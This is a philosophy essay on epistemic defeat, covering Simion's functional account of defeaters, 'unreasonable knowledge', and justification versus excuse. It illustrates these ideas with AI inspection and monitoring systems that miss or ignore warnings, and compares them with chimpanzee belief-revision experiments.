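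Other philosophers doubt that unregistered evidence can defeat a belief's justification. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* defends the traditional view that justification depends on the evidence people have, and uses a separate notion of "robust" justification to explain what goes wrong when people inquire irresponsibly. *Against normative defeat* argues that this kind of defeat, if it were real, would be more bizarre than its defenders realize, whether they explain it by broken obligations or by malfunction. Someone who agrees can say that the doctor inquired badly but the belief about ulcers is as well supported as it ever was. The same would then be true of an AI system that misses a warning.

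### Why minds resemble lungs more than hearts

Simion's own explanation is based on functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is part of why hearts still exist. Philosophers call a function that comes from a history of success an etiological function. According to Simion, our cognitive capacities have the function of generating knowledge for the same sort of reason. They work properly when they operate in a way that tends to generate knowledge in normal conditions. A belief produced by such a capacity while it is working properly is justified unless something defeats it.

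In Simion's *Resistance to Evidence*, a mind that fails to take in easily available evidence has an input-level malfunction, as lungs do when there is plenty of oxygen in the room and they don't absorb it. Part of the lungs' job is to take in enough oxygen. A heart, by contrast, would still be working properly as a heart if it pumped orange juice at the normal rate.

This leads to a definition of a defeater. Suppose someone believes p on the basis of evidence e. A fact d is a defeater if the person is in a position to know d and

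P(p | e and d) < P(p | e)

where these are probabilities on the person's evidence. Nothing in this definition requires the person to have noticed d. On Simion's account, people are in a position to know a fact if they have a capacity with the function of generating knowledge that can easily take up that fact in knowers of their type. Such types have limits. No human can know every truth of arithmetic, or process everything in view at once.

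Being in a position to know something is also different from being in a position to *come* to know it. People can find out what is happening next door by walking over, but until they do, they are not in a position to know it, because they can't see through walls.

Bill is in a position to know what Mary tells him, because humans can easily learn from speech. His inability to believe women is a defect in him, not a limit that humans share. Donald's friend, by contrast, would first have to open the letters. So on Simion's definition, the unopened letters seem not to defeat the friend's justification, which fits Harman's view that cases like this leave justification intact.

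The doctor is harder to fit in, because reading a journal seems more like walking next door than like listening to Mary. Simion deals with this through social roles. Medicine survives as a profession partly because doctors keep up with research and so can treat people successfully, which makes keeping up part of working properly *as a doctor*. Only norms that promote knowledge count, so a legal system that required judges to ignore Black witnesses would not give them any epistemic reason to do so.

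A drawback of this solution is that it makes the line between knowing and coming to know less sharp than the example of the wall suggests, because a role can make unread articles count as available. The same uncertainty applies to a model with a search tool. For a general chatbot, a retraction notice it has not looked up is like the room next door. But if the model is a literature-review tool sold to researchers, checking for retractions is arguably part of its role, and the notice would then count as a defeater even if the tool never searched for it.

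### A gauge with a note beside it

Suppose an AI system inspects a factory by examining photographs. In one photograph, a pressure gauge shows a normal reading, and a paper note on the pipe beside it says "out of order". Any human inspector would notice the note. The system does not register it and reports that the pressure is normal, which happens to be true. Simion does not discuss such a case, but her account suggests the following argument:

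1. If a system is in a position to know a fact that lowers the probability of one of its beliefs, that fact reduces the belief's justification, even if the system does not register it.
2. The note lowers the probability that the pressure is normal.
3. The system has a capacity for interpreting photographs, and the function of that capacity is to generate knowledge.
4. Systems of this type can easily take up the note through that capacity.
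5. Therefore, the note reduces the justification of the system's belief.

Anyone who rejects external defeaters will reject the first premise. The second premise is easy to accept, because the note works like the warning about the car's stuck camera. Even if workers sometimes forget to remove such notes after a repair, the note still makes the gauge's reading weaker evidence.

The system might also miss a second note, below the first, that reads "repaired this morning". The first note alone lowers the probability of p, so it fits the definition of a defeater, but the two notes together leave the probability roughly where it was. It therefore seems better to compare P(p | e) with the probability of p given *everything* the system is in a position to know. By that comparison, the system's confidence matches the available evidence, but only by luck, because it would have been just as confident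 without the second note.

### Whether AI systems have the function of generating knowledge

The third premise is more doubtful, because it isn't obvious that an AI system has any function of this kind. An etiological function needs a history of success, but Simion (2025), in *Knowledge-First Epistemology*, does not require that history to span generations. A helpful mutation can acquire a function within one lifetime, and so can a trait that persists through learning. The trait must have produced some benefit, and that benefit must help explain why the trait still exists.

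Training a neural network looks like such a process, since it strengthens connections that lead to good scores, but a network can score well without knowing the answers. In the Covid detector that DeGrave and colleagues built, training kept connections that responded to the height of patients' shoulders because they helped separate two collections of X-rays. If their history determines their function, their function is to separate the collections, and they were working properly when they ignored the lungs. Judging a network by its training history alone could therefore excuse the shortcuts that make its answers untrustworthy.

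Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, distinguish an artifact's design function, which comes from what its designer intended, from its etiological function, which comes from the past success of artifacts of its type. A knife usually has the same function in both senses, but the two can differ. In their example, a design flaw leaves a cancer-detecting AI unable to recognize the simplest tumors. The system works exactly as designed, but Simion and Kelp hold that it malfunctions, because recognizing tumors is part of why AI systems for diagnosing cancer continue to exist, and the etiological function takes priority when the two conflict.

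This supports the third premise for the factory system if companies keep using inspection systems because they learn from these systems which equipment is safe. It supports the premise less for the first system of a new kind, which has a design function but no successful predecessors. On this account, such a system would have to be useful for a while before it acquired an etiological function.

It is harder to say what obligations general-purpose systems have. The philosopher J. Adam Carter argues that Simion and Kelp face a dilemma, which they summarize in their reply to him in *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion 2024). Not all AI systems have the function of representing the world accurately. AlphaCode, a program from Google DeepMind, exists to write useful code, and YouTube's recommendation system exists to keep people watching. If only accuracy-related functions create obligations, then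 AlphaCode can't count as trustworthy, but if all functions do, then YouTube's system could be perfectly trustworthy while it spreads conspiracy theories.

Kelp and Simion accept that a system designed to keep people watching could be trustworthy, but only with respect to keeping people watching. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who reliably carries out the boss's orders, however terrible. This may be a good answer about trustworthiness, but it makes the argument about knowledge harder to extend. If a system's only function is to hold people's attention, it is not malfunctioning when it overlooks evidence against a conspiracy theory. Chatbots may well have the functions of both informing people and holding their attention, since people keep using them partly because they are informative and partly because they are pleasant to talk to.

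Flores's book review, *Resistance to Evidence, by Mona Simion*, raises a similar doubt about people. Human minds may have evolved to generate knowledge only when it is useful, and to produce comforting falsehoods otherwise. Some psychologists think we have a "psychological immune system" that protects us from despair but leaves us ignorant. Flores thinks Simion could answer that only some parts of the mind have the function of generating knowledge, and that other parts sometimes mask their work. This answer fits neural networks fairly well. When a model's encoder preserves the color of a blue banana but the model still outputs "yellow", one part may be doing its job while another overrides it.

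Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, challenges Simion and Kelp on why functions should create obligations at all. They reply that functional items are supposed to fulfill their functions only when they are working normally in normal conditions. A GPS unit that nobody installs in a car does nothing wrong by never guiding anyone. This qualification excuses some failures caused by defective input channels. If an image upload fails, conditions are not normal, and the model can't be at fault for missing what the picture showed. It could still be at fault for missing that there was no picture, because that was evident from its own input.

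Simion argues that epistemic norms have force because knowledge is generally good for our survival. Flores objects that a biological function doesn't by itself create an obligation. The uterus has the function of nourishing a fetus, but nobody is obliged to become pregnant because of that. Flores suggests that epistemic norms instead get their force from our shared need to identify people whose word we can rely on. If so, they could apply to AI systems more directly than Simion's biological account suggests, since many people now rely on these systems for information.

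### What type of knower an AI system is

The most difficult premise is that systems of this *type* can easily take up the note. Simion acknowledges that sorting knowers into types raises a version of the generality problem, but is not very troubled by it because we have a strong intuitive sense of human limits. We have no comparable sense of what is normal for an AI system. Two networks with the same structure can have very different abilities after training, and a software update can suddenly change what a system does.

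We can add two more signs that the gauge is broken. One is a rattle that anyone nearby would hear, but that the system can't detect because it has no microphone. The other is that the needle has not moved by even one pixel in three weeks of photographs, all of which the system receives. People would rarely notice this, but ordinary software could easily detect it. The table shows which signs are available to the system on different views of what type of system it is.

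| Type | Note | Rattle | Motionless needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| This very model | No | No | No, if the model regularly misses such patterns |
| A human observer | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Networks with the same architecture | Probably | No | Probably |
| Systems with the same intended purpose | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| Anyone or anything doing the same job with the same inputs | Yes | No | Yes, where such checks are common |

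The type can't be this very model, because then every blind spot would be a fixed limit, like our inability to see through walls. A model that never registers notes beside gauges would have missed nothing it should have registered. Only occasional lapses would count, such as overlooking one note after registering a hundred others. The same reasoning would excuse Bill if we assigned him to the type "people who can't believe women". It would also let developers protect a system's justification by making the system worse at registering evidence.

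Choosing the human observer avoids that result but risks faulting the system for lacking senses it never had. Simion's definition reduces this risk somewhat, because it requires the system itself to have the relevant capacity, and a system without a microphone can't hear. How much it reduces the risk depends on how we count capacities. If the relevant capacity is vision in general, a berry's redness counts as available to a color-blind person, because they have vision and most humans can easily see that the berry is red. That seems too harsh. The color is not available to them if the capacity is red-green color vision. The same problem arises for an AI system that can process pictures but not small print.

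The human standard can also be too low. Kelp and Simion mention that AI systems are now much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers. Suppose a fault makes such a system overlook early signs it would normally detect, so it performs only as well as an average doctor. By the human standard, it has missed nothing it should have detected. But the signs were in the scan, and similar systems detect them easily, so it seems clear that this one is malfunctioning. The motionless needle is a simpler example.

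### Architecture, design and job

Comparing the system to other networks with the same architecture works better for these examples, because the system is then excused for missing the rattle but not the needle. Experiments can also help show what an architecture allows. For instance, mirages became much rarer when Ahmed and colleagues retrained their models, so they were not due to a limit of the architecture.

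The difficulty is deciding how much training to allow. With enough of the right examples, a large network could learn to detect almost anything in a picture, so hardly any blind spot would count as a limit. If we allow only the training a network has actually had, we judge the model only by what it can already detect. KataGo shows how hard it is to choose a standard between these extremes. Amateurs can easily tell when a ring of stones is in danger, but three different defenses failed to teach Go programs to do this reliably. This may be a limit of those architectures, or researchers may not have found the right training yet. On this view, we can't say whether KataGo missed available evidence until we know which.

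Human cases suggest that architecture is not enough to settle what a system should have registered either. A radiologist and a plumber have the same kind of brain, but if both overlook a small fracture on an X-ray, only the radiologist should have registered it.

A third possibility is to ask what the system's designers intended it to do. Alvin Plantinga built a theory of knowledge around this idea in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). Roughly, he held that a belief can be knowledge only if it comes from faculties working as their design plan specifies, in the kind of environment the plan is for. The plan must also be aimed at true beliefs and reliably produce them. AI systems have literal designers, so the theory may seem to suit them even better than it suits people.

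However, the designers of a neural network mostly design its structure and training. They have no plan for what it should do when there is a note beside a gauge, and they have no intentions about many of its other blind spots either. Where they do have a plan, it may be a bad one, as with the cancer-detecting AI. Plantinga's theory can still deny that this AI knows a patient has no tumor when it reports so, because a plan that overlooks simple tumors is not good at producing true beliefs of that kind. But the fault then lies in the plan, and nothing in the system has malfunctioned. Simion and Kelp instead locate the fault in the system by comparing it with other cancer-detecting AIs.

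That comparison suggests that the system's job determines what it should register, as does Simion's treatment of the doctor. According to Kelp and Simion, the philosopher Rune Nyrup similarly proposes that an AI system's obligations come from the norms that should govern the social practices in which it participates. They object that this would subject factory machines to moral norms merely because they have replaced human workers. The objection is weaker for epistemic norms. It sounds odd to say that a robot welder ought to be kind, but not that a system that has replaced an inspector ought to register what inspectors register.

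On this view, the same model can have a defeater in one job but not in another. Suppose one company uses a language model to advise doctors and another uses the same model as a character in a video game. If the model's information about a drug is out of date, its belief about the drug could be unjustified in the clinic and justified in the game. This is strange if justification depends only on what is inside the system, but no stranger than Simion's verdicts on the doctor and Gerry.

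The standard for a job also rises over time. The leading image models of mid-2024 did poorly on BlindTest, but newer ones have nearly solved it. If a company still uses one of the old models for work that involves overlapping shapes, that model is something like the doctor who stopped reading. It has not changed, but other systems that do the same work can now easily register evidence that used to be out of reach for such systems.

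I think the most plausible option is to compare a system with the people or machines that ordinarily do the same job *with the same inputs*. This excuses the system for missing the rattle, since no inspector working only from photographs would hear it. If inspectors need to hear the equipment, the company is at fault for not installing a microphone, and the company's belief that the equipment is safe, rather than the system's, may lack justification. Because the comparison includes both people and machines, the system should register the note, as people would, and should register the motionless needle if other inspection software does.

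This does not solve the generality problem, because we could describe the job as inspecting the factory or as reading gauges, and a system that only has to read gauges may have no need to register notes. A company could also describe the job narrowly to excuse a bad system. We can resist this by asking what people use the reports for. If managers rely on them to decide whether a boiler is safe, the system is doing an inspector's job, however the company describes it. Perhaps nobody does everything the comparison requires, because people catch some faults and software catches others. Whether the system should have registered the evidence then depends on what counts as "easily". Evidence seems to qualify if at least one kind of inspector routinely finds it, but not if only a combination of several specialists would.

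### Evidence that gets lost after it arrives

The note might fail to affect the report because the encoder reduces it to a gray smudge, or because the encoder preserves the words but the language model does not use them. "Input-level malfunction" describes the first case well, but not the second if the encoder's output already counts as an input that the system has taken in.

Flores makes a related criticism of Simion's account of people. Simion does say that a mind malfunctions if it takes up a defeater and fails to update, but Flores argues that the book concentrates on failures to take in evidence and says too little about what goes wrong afterward. For example, someone who dislikes a study's conclusion may read the study carefully and then search for reasons to distrust its authors or for other explanations of the data. This person has taken in the evidence but processes it badly.

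Current AI systems often fail to use evidence they already have. In the two models that Veikherman and colleagues studied, most errors came from evidence that the model had encoded but not used. When Zhang and Li reversed the data, the agents that kept their original answers had also received everything they needed to revise them. Flores notes that giving people more evidence does not help if they respond to it defensively. Similarly, a sharper photograph would help a system that sees only a gray smudge, but not one that has encoded the words "out of order" and still reports normal pressure.

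## Whether an ignored defeater takes knowledge away

Suppose an AI system that monitors a boiler reads the gauge correctly and comes to believe that the pressure is normal. The maintenance software then sends a message saying that the gauge is faulty. The system registers the message but keeps its belief. Ignoring the message is a mistake. But the message may also be mistaken, and then it is less clear whether the system loses any knowledge by ignoring it.

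In one version of this case, the gauge works, and the message is false because someone typed the wrong gauge number. In the other, the message is true and the gauge is stuck on "normal", but the pressure happens to be normal.

The version with the stuck gauge is like the stopped clock. Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, point out that when evidence that a source is unreliable is accurate, the subject had no knowledge to lose. The message can still reduce the system's justification, since nothing had suggested a fault before it arrived. The main dispute is therefore about the false message. Nagel (2019), in *Losing knowledge by thinking about thinking*, reports that some philosophers think such cases show that any grounds for knowledge can be defeated, while others think there can be "unreasonable knowledge".

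### Unreasonable knowledge

The phrase comes from Lasonen Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*. Suzy sees a red object in normal light and knows that it is red. A trustworthy authority then tells her, falsely, that red lights are shining on it, but she goes on believing that it is red. Most philosophers say that she no longer knows this. Lasonen Aarnio argues that she may still know it:

1. Suzy knew the color at first, so her belief was safe, meaning that she could not easily have been wrong.
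2. She keeps the belief on the same basis as before.
3. The false report does not change her eyesight, the light or the object.
4. Her belief is therefore still safe.

Suzy could easily have given up her belief when she heard the report, but that doesn't make the belief unsafe, because safety concerns only how easily someone could have held a *false* belief.

One could object that Suzy now uses a different and worse method, since she trusts her eyes despite evidence that they are misleading her. Lasonen Aarnio replies that a generally bad method can still produce safe beliefs. For example, if a barometer is accurate only at low air pressure, someone who uses it only on high mountains could not easily get a false reading.

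A true warning does not always rule out safe belief. Suppose a boiler's gauge sticks only above ten bar, and a valve keeps the pressure below eight. A message that the gauge is faulty is then true, but the gauge's current reading is still a safe basis for belief.

Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that Suzy deserves criticism. Reasonable people follow policies that tend to produce knowledge across a wide range of normal situations, and ignoring warnings is not such a policy. Someone disposed to trust their eyes despite a false warning will usually do the same when the warning is true, because they can't tell the two situations apart.

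We can work this out for the boiler. Suppose that on 100 occasions the gauge shows "normal" and a fault message arrives. The gauge is stuck on 80 of them and working perfectly on the other 20. Suppose also that the pressure is normal on 60% of the occasions when the gauge is stuck. A system that ignores every message ends up with:

| Gauge | Occasions | True beliefs | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
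| Working | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Stuck | 80 | 48 | 32 |

On Lasonen Aarnio's view, the 20 true beliefs from the working gauge can be knowledge. But the policy that preserves them also produces 32 false beliefs about a boiler and 48 that are true only by luck. A system that suspends judgment whenever a message arrives loses the 20 pieces of knowledge but avoids the 32 false beliefs.

This also helps explain why people tend to deny that Suzy knows. In ordinary cases, people know things *because* they form beliefs in a reasonable way, so unreasonableness is usually a good sign that someone lacks knowledge. Lasonen Aarnio thinks we rely on this sign even in unusual cases where it misleads us. On this view, knowledge is like other achievements that people sometimes reach by bad methods. A mountaineer might reach a difficult summit only by carrying no spare gas and turning back dangerously late. We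 can criticize this recklessness without denying that the mountaineer got to the top.

Moeller (2014), in *Defeasible Knowledge*, agrees that a lack of safety can't explain some of our judgments about defeat. But this conclusion can support either side, since someone who is confident that Suzy has lost her knowledge can infer that knowledge requires more than safe belief.

### Explaining away the appearance of defeat

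Baker-Hytch and Benton consider several ways in which a false warning might make an otherwise safe belief unsafe. In one example, someone gets the right answer from a working calculator, and "Devious Dave" then falsely claims that it gives wrong answers half the time. The philosopher John Hawthorne has suggested that how close a possible situation is may depend partly on how similar the subject's experiences in it are to their actual experiences. Situations in which Dave says the same thing and the calculator is faulty would then count as close, so the belief would be unsafe.

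Baker-Hytch and Benton object that this gives similar experiences too much weight. A brain in a vat could have the same experiences as someone in the ordinary world, and we do not want that possibility to make all ordinary beliefs unsafe. The same problem would arise for the boiler system, since a hacker could send it fake readings that look just like real ones.

They also argue that it is hard to describe defeat in terms of probability. In the boiler example, the pressure is normal on 68 of the 100 occasions. A fault message therefore seems to lower the probability that the pressure is normal from almost 100% to 68%. But this assumes that the system's evidence is only that the gauge *shows* "normal". Some philosophers hold that everything a subject knows is part of the subject's evidence. If p is the claim that the pressure is normal, e is the rest of the evidence, and d is the fault message,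 then

P(p | p, e and d) = 1

On this view, no message can lower the probability of p as long as the system knows p.

The alternative is to count only the reading as evidence. Baker-Hytch and Benton argue that it is then unclear how the system could have known the pressure in the first place. The hypothesis that the pressure is abnormal but the gauge shows "normal" anyway guarantees the reading, so the reading cannot favor p over that hypothesis.

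The argument is correct, but the hypothesis can remain very improbable. Suppose the pressure is normal 60% of the time and the gauge is right 98% of the time, whatever the pressure. A "normal" reading raises the probability of p from 60% to 98.7%, and the probability of the rival hypothesis from 0.8% to only 1.3%. Someone who thinks knowledge requires only a high enough probability can accept these figures. Baker-Hytch and Benton reply that, on such a view, a subject could keep knowledge despite a weak defeater, as long as the probability stayed above the threshold. That does not seem absurd, since a 1% chance of a fault is a reason to be slightly less confident but perhaps not to stop believing.

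Their own explanation uses two rules. The primary rule is to believe something only if you know it. The second rule, which follows from trying to obey the first, is to stop believing something if you come to think you don't know it. They compare these to traffic rules. A driver must stop at a red light, so a driver who thinks the light is red should stop. If a tree hides the light, a driver who fails to stop breaks the primary rule but is less blameworthy, because the driver was ready to stop at any light that seemed red.

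Someone who accepts a false warning but keeps the belief breaks only the second rule. Baker-Hytch and Benton think this explains why the person seems irrational, even if they still have knowledge.

This explanation works less well for a system that ignores the message. Such a system never concludes that it lacks knowledge, so it breaks neither rule. Baker-Hytch and Benton accept that dismissing a warning as irrelevant avoids breaking the second rule. But ignoring the message seems at least as bad as accepting it and keeping the belief anyway. Lasonen Aarnio's explanation covers both cases, because both systems would make the same mistakes when messages were true.

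### The case for defeat

On Simion's account, a defeater is a fact that a subject is in a position to know and that lowers the probability of a belief on the subject's evidence. Although the message is false, the fact that the maintenance software sent it lowers the probability that the pressure is normal. The system therefore has less justification for its belief, whether or not it takes the message into account. If the justification falls far enough, the belief is no longer justified, and the system no longer knows that the pressure is normal.

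*Reliabilism and Defeat* also notes that nobody can pay attention to all the evidence they have, so people constantly select what to consider. It argues that someone who considers only the evidence for a conclusion, and ignores plenty of evidence against it, is not justified in believing it. The paper adds that it would be strange if ignoring evidence mattered when the person already had it but not when it arrived later.

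According to the other argument, if the boiler system still knows that the pressure is normal, it can conclude that its gauge was right despite the message. After ignoring a hundred such messages, it could conclude that the gauge has a perfect record and that the maintenance software is useless, without having checked either.

Brown (2022), in *Replies to Fratantonio and Lasonen-Aarnio; Goldberg; Greco; Kelp, Carter and Simion; Littlejohn*, defends defeat on similar grounds. Some philosophers hold that a person can rationally believe something while believing that their evidence does not support it. Brown argues that this view would permit obviously bad reasoning, and that our beliefs about the world should fit our beliefs about what our evidence supports. On Brown's view, a system that accepts the message could not rationally go on believing that the pressure is normal.

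Brown's argument gives good reason to think the system is irrational, but Lasonen Aarnio already agrees that people who ignore defeaters are unreasonable. The argument doesn't show that the system loses knowledge unless knowledge requires a rational or justified belief. The two sides may agree about everything that is wrong with the system and still disagree about that requirement.

Accepting that defeaters can take knowledge away also creates problems. In a review of Brown's book *Fallibilism*, McGlynn (2019) describes a detective who correctly deduces from several known facts that Polly committed a theft. A trusted colleague then says that the detective has probably misjudged the evidence. Brown holds that the detective can lose knowledge of the conclusion and still know all the facts behind it. This means giving up the principle that people know whatever they competently deduce from things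 they know. McGlynn doubts that the colleague's remark could remove knowledge of the conclusion without also removing knowledge of at least one premise.

Reliabilists also have to avoid the opposite error of letting ignored evidence make a guess count as reliable. *Reliabilism and Defeat* suggests that ignored evidence could count when we decide which beliefs are similar enough to compare for reliability. An ignored fault message would then make the system's belief less reliable, because many similar beliefs would come from broken gauges. But if a system guessed that the pressure was normal and ignored an excellent gauge reading that confirmed it, the guess would count as reliable, because most guesses accompanied by such readings are true. The paper calls this problem "uplift" and concludes that reliabilists need two different measures of similarity to avoid it.

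None of these philosophers discusses the boiler, but their views suggest the following verdicts.

| View | False message, working gauge | True message, stuck gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Lasonen Aarnio | The system can still know, but is unreasonable | It never knew |
| Baker-Hytch and Benton | The system can still know | It never knew |
| Simion | Its justification falls, and it loses knowledge if the message is strong enough | It never knew, and its justification falls |
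| Brown | It loses its justification and its knowledge | It never knew, and it loses its justification |

The disagreement matters less for choosing between systems. A system that ignores fault messages will ignore true ones as well as false ones, so a company should prefer a system that responds to them, even if one that ignores them sometimes retains knowledge.

### Knowers that do not reflect

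A program that can't process fault messages also raises the question of whether something must be able to respond to undermining defeaters to know anything at all. Infants and animals suggest that it need not. A baby who sees a bottle seems to know where it is, and a dog can know that its owner has come home, though neither seems to think about whether its eyes are working. If knowledge required the ability to question one's sources, babies and dogs would apparently know nothing.

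Jennifer Lackey's *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection* (2005) examines an objection to the view that we need independent reasons to trust what others tell us. Critics of this view point out that small children lack such reasons but still learn from what they hear. Lackey replies that a version of the objection also affects the critics' own view, which requires that a person have no undefeated defeaters. A creature that cannot have defeaters meets this condition only trivially.

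A program that can't process warnings likewise deserves no credit for having registered no defeaters. Babies and dogs are different because they do respond to some evidence. A dog that runs to the door and finds nobody there will usually stop behaving as if its owner had arrived.

Simion holds that a subject can have a defeater without being sophisticated enough to think of it as one. This counts against defining defeaters as evidence that one is not in a position to know something, since many simple creatures could not understand such evidence. Simion also cites an example showing that the definition covers too much. Being unable to find the thermometer may be evidence that you are not in a position to know your grandfather has a fever, but it does not defeat your justification for believing he does.

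On this view, a baby or a dog can lose justification without being able to think about its sources. The argument from infants and animals may therefore show that knowledge does not require reflection, but it does not show that knowledge is immune to defeat.

### What chimpanzees do when a clue turns out to be false

Some animals may also reflect more than the argument assumes. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó distinguish responding to reasons from responding to them reflectively. They argue that many animals can respond to reasons, and that responding to undermining defeaters would be an important sign of reflection. An animal that sees food in one place and then sees it moved only has to update its belief about the food, whereas an undermining defeater requires it to reassess evidence it has already used.

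Schleihauf and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), tested this in a series of experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda, where chimpanzees had to work out which box contained food. A weak clue might be the sound of a treat in a shaken box, and a strong one might be a direct view of the treat (404 Media, *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*). The chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice when the evidence for the other box was weaker, and to change it when that evidence was stronger. A formal model of rational belief revision had predicted this pattern.

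In the fifth experiment, an earlier clue turned out to be false. According to ScienceAlert, either the piece of apple was only a picture on the clear plastic or the rattling came from a rock. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often in these cases and favored the more reliable clue.

A simple calculation shows why this is rational. Suppose there is food in either box A or box B, and both are equally likely at first. A rattle in B makes B three times as likely as A, and the sight of an apple in A multiplies the odds in favor of A by nine. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the study.)

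| Evidence | Odds of A to B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rattle in B | 1 to 3 | B |
| Rattle in B and apple in A | 3 to 1 | A |
| Rattle in B, but the apple in A was a picture | 1 to 3 | B |

Learning about the picture cancels the evidence for A without adding new evidence of food in B, so the earlier rattle becomes decisive again. An animal that remembered only its latest conclusion, and not the clues behind it, would have no reason to go back to B.

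Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees think about their own thinking (metacognition) when they evaluate conflicting evidence. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* explains that people have long considered revising beliefs in response to such evidence a mark of human rationality because it seems to depend on this reflection.

A simpler explanation may be possible in some cases. A chimpanzee that sees a rock in a box might conclude that the box contains a rock *instead of* food, which would make the rock a rebutting defeater. Researchers could check this, as with fault warnings in a neural network, by showing the rock to chimpanzees that had never heard the rattle. If the rock only undermines the rattle as evidence, it should have little effect on them.

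Success on such tests would be good evidence that an animal or a machine can reassess its grounds, but it would not show how it does so. On a similar task, some small language models often drop a well-supported answer when a user withdraws just one of the reasons for it. These models may still know things, just as a dog that failed a similar test might still know its owner is home. But any knowledge they have depends more heavily on surroundings in which their sources are rarely wrong.

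### Justified beliefs and excused ones

Now suppose that the gauge sticks on "normal", the pressure rises, and no warning arrives. The system falsely believes that the pressure is normal, so it doesn't know the pressure. But it has done what a good inspector would have done with the same information. Whether its belief is justified depends on how we distinguish a justification from an excuse.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge. On his view, a person fooled by a perfect illusion has an excuse, like the driver who could not see the red light. The boiler system's false belief would likewise be unjustified but excusable, and so would a false belief that a system formed from invented sensor data indistinguishable from real data.

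Brown argues that this leaves out the important difference between a justified belief, which needs no excuse, and one that is only excused. A scientist may believe a false theory that all the available evidence supports, while someone else may believe a conclusion because of a tempting fallacy they can't recognize. Neither has knowledge, and perhaps neither is to blame, but Brown says only the scientist's belief is justified.

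In AI, Brown's distinction separates a bad input channel from bad processing. A system that reasons well from a stuck gauge is like the scientist. A system with a flaw it can't detect that makes it misinterpret a correct reading is more like the person who commits the fallacy. Engineers have reason to distinguish these cases because a new gauge would fix only the first system. Calling both beliefs "excused" hides this difference, although Williamson could describe it in other terms.

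A system that ignores a true fault message is harder to excuse. On some accounts, a person has an excuse if they did what someone disposed to follow the rules would have done. The system has no excuse on these accounts, because a good inspector would have stopped relying on the gauge. Baker-Hytch and Benton suggest that a person in unfriendly surroundings has an excuse if they follow the second rule. A system that dismisses every message follows that rule, because it never comes to think that it lacks knowledge. So on their view the system seems to have an excuse for the habit that makes it dangerous, unless they add a requirement to take warnings seriously.

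Brown mentions a third status, exemption, which applies to anyone or anything the rules do not cover. The scientist and the person who commits the fallacy are not exempt, but a mechanical thermometer presumably is. A program that can't process any kind of warning may be closer to the thermometer. If it is exempt, we can't criticize it for ignoring the fault message, but we can criticize the company for relying on it to decide whether a boiler is safe.
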